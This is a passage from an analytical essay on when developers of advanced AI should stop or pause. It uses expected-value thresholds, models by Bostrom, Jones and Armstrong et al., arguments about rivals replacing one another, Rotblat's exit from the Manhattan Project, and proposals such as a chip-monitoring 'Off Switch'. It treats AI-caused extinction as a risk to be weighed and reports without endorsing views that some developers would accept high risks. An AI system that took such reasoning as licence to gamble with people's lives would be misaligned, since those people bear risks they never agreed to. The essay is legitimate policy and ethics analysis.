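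A pause can also be worthwhile because of what the developer learns. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is certain to be fatal, and otherwise it is harmless. With the same loss, going ahead has an expected value of −B, and abandoning the work is worth zero. If a test could reveal which is true, the developer could continue only if the technology is harmless, which gives an expected value of 0.8B minus the cost of the test. He should run the test before deciding whether to continue. Real tests are much less reliable, so the gain would be smaller.

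The usual reason to pause and keep the option of building later is that extinction would be permanent, while a pause can be lifted. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of its harm is irreversible. But pausing can also involve irreversible losses, because people die during a pause, and one meant to be brief can become a permanent ban.

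Waiting is also useless if nothing improves in the meantime. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that delaying AI research would be useless in this way. He compares the problem of controlling a very intelligent machine with that of building a car battery that lasts for 600 kilometres. Nobody has solved it yet, but people know where the solution will come from. He expects the solution to the control problem to come from progress in AI, so delaying AI would delay the solution too. In the terms used here, he is claiming that p′ equals p.

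Agar is right that a pause must exempt safety research, and that some of this research needs advanced systems. But the battery is a poor comparison. A designer whose battery runs out after 500 kilometres can build another one, and counting on progress is reasonable when failures are survivable. Also, even if someone eventually solves the control problem, the solution may come too late.

### The cost of not building

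In his 2010 post on the IEET site, Goertzel answered the comparison with the Holocaust by saying that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma". He expected AGI to cure diseases, lengthen lives, and help people cope with other dangerous technologies already on the way. His point is that stopping also has victims, and d may be very large.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since worked this out in detail. In 2003 he had shown that if one counts everybody who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people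 have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or in other words as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

This is the same stopping threshold, with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The result is so high because extinction, counted this way, deprives each person of only the 40 years he or she had left. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 20/60, or 33 per cent, which is still far more risk than most of Goertzel's critics would tolerate.

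Bostrom then lets the risk fall with time. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his model recommends launching immediately at a risk of 5 per cent, waiting about eight months at 20 per cent and waiting more than nine years at 50 per cent. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest waits come in between. In general, the time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

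(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, a year's safety work lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime, four-fifths of whom would have survived the launch. Waiting therefore saves almost as many people as it loses, so the best wait is short. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now, so he overstates the deaths during the next few years of waiting about threefold. With 0.8 per cent in his formula, the best wait at a risk of 20 per cent is about 11 years instead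 of eight months. It would be somewhat shorter if the formula accounted for the population ageing during the wait.

Other reasonable changes also have large effects. If people discount future years of life at 3 per cent a year and safety work makes no progress, a 50 per cent risk goes from being worth taking immediately to never being worth taking. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. His main point, which does not depend on them, is that people die while developers wait, so some rate of safety progress must be too slow to justify waiting.

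Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing, probably for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety when they have the actual system to study. In one version of his model, they keep testing the system, and the developer follows a rule for responding to the results instead of choosing a launch date in advance. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. Such tests identify terrible systems quite well but usually cannot distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20, which a developer with a threshold in that range would need to do. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

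In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and treats people as though they wanted only long and pleasant lives. He suspects that the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. His guess is a fair challenge to a figure of 97 per cent. Bostrom himself says that his analysis omits important considerations and does not on its own support any particular policy.

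### How much risk growth could justify

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year that people use it. He made up the 1 per cent figure for illustration. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI is worthwhile while this multiple is below 10, the ratio of growth to risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money, so they should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches 10.

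When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a parameter called γ is 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5 and society should never start.

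In a second model, people take the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These are also stopping thresholds, where L is the value of the world without AI and B is the improvement AI would bring. A threshold of 4.9 per cent means that extinction is about 19 times as bad as success is good. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth does not raise the threshold much, whereas doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises it a great deal. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for accepting a large risk rests on longer life. On the more cautious of these assumptions, a developer who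 promises only prosperity has a threshold of a few per cent.

Jones points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people would disagree. He also says that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and only then to apply cut-offs like these. In his model, giving the future more weight lowers the cut-off if AI brings only wealth, but can push it above 90 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because so many future people would live longer. This result assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever, with no option to delay. If those people could get the same longer lives from a safer system built ten years later, they would lose very little from a pause. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. In August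 2025 he reported an error in his code, and his corrected version finds some cases in which a pause is optimal.

For someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, the important drawback of waiting is that another catastrophe might happen first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that chance against the risk of launching. If other catastrophes had a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as another year's work raised the chance of surviving AGI by more than about one in a thousand. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to launch despite a few per cent risk of disaster.

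An opposing view to all these calculations is that developers should first reduce the risk to a negligible level. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives reasons for this: humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, and it may be too late to act if people wait for more advanced systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the institute whose "Scary Idea" Goertzel attacked in 2010, call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry and others take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

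The delay formula supports this view if L is enormous and safety work keeps reducing the risk while delay causes only modest losses. The developer should then keep waiting until the risk is very small. If the risk stops falling at 3 per cent while other dangers accumulate, going ahead may have the higher expected value, and anyone who still insists on a negligible risk needs a different reason.

### Rights against risk

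One possible reason is that the calculation weighs one person's gains against another's losses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people. An absolute right would rule out driving, so in his view the right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, I am allowed to endanger you by driving because you are allowed to do the same to me, and we are both better off with roads.

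If a project's expected losses outweigh its benefits overall, it cannot be to everyone's advantage, so Hansson's condition forbids whatever the threshold forbids. It is often stricter, because some people can lose even when the average person gains. Suppose, as in Bostrom's more modest case, that success would leave everybody with 60 years to live. Someone who now has ten years left gains from the gamble if the risk is below about 83 per cent, but someone with 55 years left gains only if it is below about 8 per cent. A 20 per cent risk could therefore be good for the first person but seriously wrong the second. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. Jones likewise finds that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich.

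Hansson's condition leaves open which benefits make a system fair, how to treat people who do not exist yet, and what a developer should do when stopping would deprive dying people of a cure. The dying could complain that the healthy are protecting themselves by denying them that cure. Another question is whether those at risk have consented. Unlike a patient facing surgery, the world's population has no obvious way to give or refuse consent.

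### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a danger before anyone has established that it is real. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The threshold does not require certainty of harm either. A much stronger version of the principle would prohibit any activity that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this version gives no guidance, because acting and not acting usually both carry risks. For example, if a new drug is forbidden, people it would have saved may die.

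Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people can identify the worst outcomes but cannot say how likely they are, it may be right to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that they should also consider what they would lose by taking the precaution and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe. The principle is stricter than the threshold, because a disaster can count against a project even if nobody has shown that its probability is above 10 per cent or any other figure.

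Goertzel told Shapira that there is no rational way to estimate the probability of doom. If that is right, he cannot claim that the risk of his work is below the threshold. Sunstein designed his principle for exactly this situation, and the worst outcome of building AGI is the end of humanity. Goertzel's best answer would be that without AGI some other technology might end humanity too. If both courses can end in extinction and nobody can say which is more likely to, comparing worst outcomes doesn't show which to choose. The philosopher Hans Jonas would have broken the tie by giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones.

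Other appeals to precaution give a developer little help in deciding whether, say, a 5 per cent risk of disaster is too high. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have lasted about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. He concludes that because the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain, those who would build more of it have a duty of caution, though he does not call for an end to AI research.

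### Who has to prove what

Goertzel expected his critics to prove danger, while some of them expected him to prove safety. At a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists argued that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. But the threshold for stopping determines only how strong the evidence must be, not who must produce it.

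Criminal courts face a similar choice between errors. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of guilt. Similarly, if a technology would bring a benefit B if safe and a loss L if destructive, its developer should continue only when at least L/(B + L) sure that it is safe. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the developer must be at least 90 per cent sure, and a lack of proof that the technology is dangerous does not justify that much confidence.

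He also doesn't need the mathematical proof of safety that Goertzel doubted anyone could give. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This standard is weaker than proof but stricter than the threshold. Scientists might keep disagreeing about a project whose risk was in fact quite low, which would delay any benefits.

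Expected value can be used to decide whether the evidence is worth producing, but not who should produce it. There are practical reasons for giving most of the work to the developer, who has the system, knows it best and chose to create the risk. Regulators treat makers of new medicines this way. The developer also has a motive to find the system safe, so other people need to be able to check the evidence.

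If the checking is inconclusive, the developer still has to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose he gives equal weight to two analyses, one putting the risk of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. He should then put the risk at 17.5 per cent, and if the loss would be nine times the benefit, he should not go ahead, even though neither analysis has been proved right.

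## Whether it matters that others would do the work anyway

Goertzel's promise to stop made no exception for rivals, but many developers would want one. If someone else is ready to do the same work, stopping may not prevent the disaster, and may make it more likely if that person is less careful. A developer can make this replaceability argument even if he admits that the risk is far above his stopping threshold, because the threshold compares his project with a world in which nobody builds the technology.

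Suppose a developer's project carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If he stops, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will go ahead, with a project that carries a 30 per cent risk. Stopping then leaves a risk of 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, so the world is safer if he continues. In general, if his own risk is p and a rival would take his place with probability q at a risk of r, continuing lowers the total risk when

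p < q × r.

Since q cannot be more than one, p must be smaller than r. So a developer who thinks his project is no safer than his rival's cannot claim to be reducing the risk, even if he is certain that the rival will go ahead.

The calculation assumes that his decision doesn't affect the rival. If his stopping would lower the rival's chance of going ahead to 60 per cent, perhaps by alarming investors or a government, the risk would be 18 per cent, slightly less than 20. But by stopping he also gives up some of the chance of success. If either project would bring the same benefit, stopping is better overall with these figures only when the loss would be more than 19 times the benefit.

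It also assumes that his project would replace the rival's. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead whether or not he does, continuing adds a second possible source of disaster. The total risk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.73, or about 42 per cent, against 27 per cent if he stops. Continuing would lower the risk only if it cut the rival's chance of going ahead from 90 per cent to below about 29 per cent. That could happen if the first project to succeed became powerful enough to prevent all the others, but competitors in a growing industry don't usually quit because one of them is doing well.

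A developer will be tempted to skew nearly all of these estimates in favour of continuing. He knows his own precautions and good intentions better than his rivals', so he is likely to put p too low and r too high. It is also convenient for him to believe that the rival cannot be stopped and that nobody would notice if he gave up. Two developers who each put their own risk at 20 per cent and the other's at 30 cannot both be right, yet each may continue in the belief that this makes the world safer. If the true figure is 25 per cent for both, and neither displaces the other, the world faces a risk of about 44 per cent.

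### Refusing a job that someone else will take

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George is a chemist with small children, and his wife has to work, which puts the family under strain. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The colleague replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably push the research with greater zeal.

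If only consequences count, George apparently ought to take the job, since the weapons will be developed more slowly if he does. But he does good there only by working half-heartedly. A company that wants to stay at the front of a dangerous field cannot offer the same defence, because it has to work about as hard as its rivals to stay there. It needs to show that its extra care does more good than speeding up the field does harm.

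Glover also considers a scientist who works on chemical weapons (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, the Polish version of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It"). The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover observes that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to find an act it would not excuse, because someone will always take a job as a hired killer or torturer.

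Glover, who is sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, does not think we can answer the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The scientist can describe his act more fully, as taking a weapons job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*. If everyone did that, the outcome would be no worse than if nobody did, so asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone.

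Glover has more faith in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful work, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If he takes the job, a rejected applicant will only complain about the shortage of posts, but if he refuses on principle, he does a little to discredit the research among his colleagues. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Each refusal can make others more likely, as each sale does in a run on a currency. Nobody knows in advance how many refusals it would take to start such a spiral.

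After Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, for a copy of an old paper. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* describes how Wiener refused, although he admitted that the man could get the material elsewhere with enough effort and that the refusal was only a formal protest. He then sent his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly* so that other scientists would have to think about the question too.

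Side effects are not always a decisive reason to refuse the work. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence and no prospect of other work, and grants that the balance might favour taking the job. He adds that somebody like Bertrand Russell could make a great difference by refusing, but that most people attract much less attention. The head of a leading AI company is more like Russell than like Glover's scientist, and so has less right to assume that a refusal would go unnoticed.

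Williams thought that George's own part in the work mattered in itself, and that a person who treats his deepest moral feelings as mere discomforts to weigh against other things loses his integrity. Glover replies that other people may suffer so that George can avoid taking part. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. Glover says that a man who could not bring himself to shoot would have an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly. Glover's objection is strong when refusing really would make things worse. When the developer only suspects that it would, his reluctance to build something destructive deserves more weight, because the suspicion is also convenient for him.

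### Harm that people do together

Some developers argue that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and eat the lunches of a hundred villagers. They return the next week with moral doubts, so each bandit takes only one bean from every villager's plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch. If many laboratories together bring a dangerous technology forward by ten years, none can excuse itself by saying it contributed only a few weeks.

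Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. Parfit withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do* (1988). "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote, and he held that people never need to appeal to the effects of what they do together. Björn Petersson, a philosopher at Lund University, defends a version of the earlier view. He suggests that an act can be wrong because of its causal connection with a particular harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. On this view, each gunman helped to kill the man, even though the other's bullet would have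 killed him anyway.

A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the replaceability argument covers only two options, continuing and stopping alone. The developer could also try to get the rival to stop, just as the gunmen could have saved the man by agreeing not to shoot.

### How a race changes the risk

The argument also assumes that the rival's risk is fixed, but a rival may cut corners because someone is chasing him. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. A team values its own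 success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams take equal precautions, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams have no reason to change their precautions any further when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

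s = µ / (e × n),

or when s reaches 1, if the formula gives a higher number. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
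| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Leaving the race can help in this model even though somebody always builds the AI, which makes q equal to 1. When enmity is 1 and no team's capability is known, three teams produce a risk of 67 per cent. If one team leaves, the other two take more care and the risk falls to 50 per cent. If another leaves, the last team has no competitors and takes full precautions. A developer who estimates r by looking at a rival during a race may therefore overestimate how dangerous that rival would be if the developer left.

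Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than risk-taking does. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Hostility between developers also raises the risk in every version of the model. The more strongly a developer believes that a rival's success would be disastrous, the more reason he has to skimp on his own precautions, yet this belief is often why he joined the race.

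Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team could make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, the last team left is dangerous too. They also assume that every team understands the danger, but a rival who sees none won't slow down when the competition disappears. The replaceability argument is strongest when rivals see no danger, so a developer who relies on it needs evidence that his rivals see none.

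### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one, and he stopped when Germany gave up the effort. In February 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. He thought scientists had no business making such weapons and tried to put the idea out of his mind, but he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled struggling with the question all summer. After Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on the bomb so that nobody would use it. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him, and he said this argument enabled him to "still [his] conscience".

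He started experiments in Liverpool in late 1939. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) write that he set off the British bomb project by confiding in his colleagues, which may be an example of one person starting what others had held back from.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos at the beginning of 1944 and soon saw that the bomb required an enormous industrial effort. Germany was losing the war and could hardly match it. He still stayed, unhappily, for most of the year because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that in March General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before. He asked to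 leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

*leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) calls Rotblat the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. Rotblat asked himself why colleagues who had joined mainly for fear of a German bomb stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations would come out right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. It seems that people who lose their original reason for working on a project can usually find another once it is under way.

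A fact about Germany could refute Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb. In the terms of the calculation, he joined because he believed q was high and left when he learned it was close to zero. It had been low for some time before he found out, so he would have done better with earlier information. A developer who says he is continuing only because of a rival should be able to say what fact about that rival would make him stop, and should be trying to find out whether it is true.

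He later decided that the reasoning would have been wrong even if Germany had built a bomb. In a passage Miller reproduces, he writes that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, whose last order from the bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany. On this view, an Allied bomb would not have prevented the attack it was meant to deter, however likely Germany was to build its own.

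Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and the Americans tested the bomb the following July. His departure also had little of the influence that Glover hopes a refusal will have. Wiener published his reasons, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat first explained his decision publicly in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), some forty years later. He was still not certain that he would act differently in a similar situation.

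### The argument in AI companies

Rotblat's rival had already given up, but AI companies' rivals are still at work. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the only kind of defence of building superintelligence he accepted was the replaceability argument. He gives an example of a bad version, in which a developer says that other people will build it anyway and he wants to be part of the action. Even if others are very likely to build it (a high q), the developer also has to show that his taking part makes the outcome better.

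Carlsmith tries to show that the AI industry is better with Anthropic in it. He argues that a leading company can study the most advanced systems, publish evidence that they are dangerous, and argue for regulation or a pause with unusual credibility. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. He recognises that the comparison is tricky, because it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he is wary of any defence that relies on the company doing good things at a crippling cost to its business. This is the right comparison to make, but its result depends heavily on how much Anthropic speeds up other developers, which is hard to measure from inside or outside the company.

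Some people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. They conclude that each company should stop, because it should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. Carlsmith objects that some companies and possible entrants appear determined to race regardless, so they would not hold back if Anthropic did.

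One company cannot stop a determined rival by setting an example. But this objection applies only to rivals who would go ahead regardless, and some may say they would because they expect everyone else to race. How far behind the rivals are also matters. If the reckless company is two years behind, the leaders could pause together for a year and still be ahead when they resumed.

Carlsmith does not think the danger means Anthropic should shut down on its own today. He does think that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that Anthropic should be ready to support the right kind of effort to stop all developers. He says a time may also come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum. A reader reasonably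 asked in the comments what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. Carlsmith's essay does not state any, though Rotblat had a definite one.

### "I will stop if you stop"

If a developer continues only because rivals would do the work anyway, he should be willing to stop when they stop. He loses little by promising this publicly, because he can continue for as long as they do. If he refuses, he presumably has another reason for continuing, such as profit, curiosity or a belief that the work is safe, and he should defend that reason instead.

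Two developers who have each promised to stop once every rival stops can go on forever, each waiting for the other. They need to agree on a date, or have someone else announce when the condition holds. Requiring every rival to stop also makes the promise very easy to keep without ever stopping, because a single holdout releases everyone else. If ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35 per cent.

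A developer also cannot sensibly keep such a promise unless he can tell whether his rivals have stopped. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the AI developer of the same surname.) The Off Switch would involve monitoring the specialised chips that advanced AI requires and restricting their use. Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt, possibly for decades, but argue that even people who see no need for one yet should want humanity to be able to stop. They admit that the system would be difficult to build and would delay the benefits of AI.

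In the race model, teams that know one another's capabilities are more dangerous than teams that know nothing. If an agreement collapsed, the information gathered by monitoring it could therefore make the renewed race worse. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve.

Companies can also take back their promises. Carlsmith discusses complaints that Anthropic had quietly weakened some of its safety commitments. He says the changes may have been reasonable, but that a company's ability to revise its own policy shows the limits of relying on voluntary rules, especially as competition intensifies. A conditional promise is particularly easy to escape, because the company that made it usually judges whether its rivals have met the condition. An outside body could make that judgement instead, and a developer who intends to keep such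 a promise should help set one up.

A more honest condition would refer to the total risk. In the original example, the developer's project carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and the rival's carries 30 per cent. Stopping therefore makes disaster less likely if the rival's chance of going ahead is below two in three. A developer who wants to minimise the risk has no reason to wait until the rival has certainly stopped. And if his project is as dangerous as the rival's, or would run alongside it without replacing it, stopping lowers the risk whatever the rival does.

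## When another person's intuition is evidence of danger

Most of the probabilities in these calculations, including a developer's guess about what his rivals would do, depend on somebody's intuition. Goertzel was willing to follow his own intuition but not to stop because of someone else's. That is hard to defend as a general policy, because someone who cannot explain a judgement may still have based it on experience. The intuitions here are predictions about what the work will do. A feeling that the work is repugnant is a moral judgement, which raises different problems.

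A person's intuition that a project will end in disaster is evidence of danger to the extent that they would be less likely to have it if the project were safe. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that they would have the intuition if the project were dangerous by the probability that they would have it if the project were safe. If a critic worries about 60 per cent of the dangerous projects she hears of and 20 per cent of the safe ones, her worry has a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who worries about every new technology has a ratio of 1, so a developer learns nothing from his worry.

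The developer multiplies his odds of danger by the ratio. If he puts the risk at 1 per cent, his odds are 1 to 99, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent. This small change could settle the decision. If disaster would be 49 times as bad as success would be good, the threshold for stopping is 2 per cent, and the critic's unexplained hunch has raised his estimate above it.

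He should adjust his estimate only for evidence that is new to him. If his 1 per cent already allows for the critic's arguments, and her intuition comes from the same arguments, raising the figure again would count them twice.

### Ten critics who agree

Now suppose ten such critics are worried, and each reached that judgement independently, though none can explain it. The developer multiplies the odds by 3 ten times, which gives odds of 59,049 to 99, or a 99.8 per cent probability of danger.

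Critics are independent if, once we know whether a project is dangerous, learning that one critic is worried doesn't make it more likely that another is. Independent critics may still agree most of the time, since good judges tend to worry about a dangerous project because it is dangerous. But if nine of the ten learned the fear from the tenth, and would have repeated it just as readily if he had been wrong, the nine add no evidence and the risk stays at about 3 per cent.

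Most groups of critics fall somewhere in between, and a formula from statistics gives a rough idea of where. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ² / m. The two are equal when

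m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so m is the effective number of independent people in the group. For ten critics with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2. Adding more critics of the same kind can never bring it above 1/ρ, or 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this kind of dependence and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* suggests that it often does not pay to consult many experts, because each additional one contributes so little, though the level of agreement differs a good deal between fields.

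If the developer treats the ten critics as 1.2 people, he multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 1.2, and the risk rises to a little under 4 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide because it describes errors in numerical estimates, whereas a critic is either worried or not. Also, nobody has measured ρ for people who worry about AGI.

For the critics Goertzel complained about, ρ was probably high. Many of them worked for one institute or read the same few authors, and people who already feared AGI had more reason than others to join. But Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing when they are not independent. One reason to agree with him is that people choose whom to believe. If a group of competent engineers heard both Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and most of them ended up worried, their choice would be some evidence of danger even though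 they all got the idea from Yudkowsky.

The developer also has to consider the people he did not hear from. In the example, the critic is unworried about 40 per cent of dangerous projects and 80 per cent of safe ones, so when someone like her is not worried, the odds of danger fall by half. Sixteen independent people who looked at the project and were not worried would roughly cancel ten who were. A developer who counts hostile comments on his blog misses those sixteen. Asking his own staff would not correct this, because people who fear a project seldom apply to work on it.

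### Where good intuitions come from

All of this depends on the likelihood ratio, and the figure of 3 was invented. The best evidence about when a real intuition deserves a high ratio comes from research on professionals. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a collaboration between two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying people with impressively good intuitions. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

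In his early work, Klein studied the commanders of firefighting companies. Under time pressure, most commanders thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They recognised the situation from more than a decade of experience, imagined carrying out the action that came to mind, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They could also notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

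A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is closer to the case of a critic without an argument. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which were not in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers then used to train new staff. A doctor who had ignored the nurses until they produced an argument would have delayed treatment that the infants needed.

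Kahneman had a different experience when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could foresee how well the person would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling was just as strong with the next candidate.

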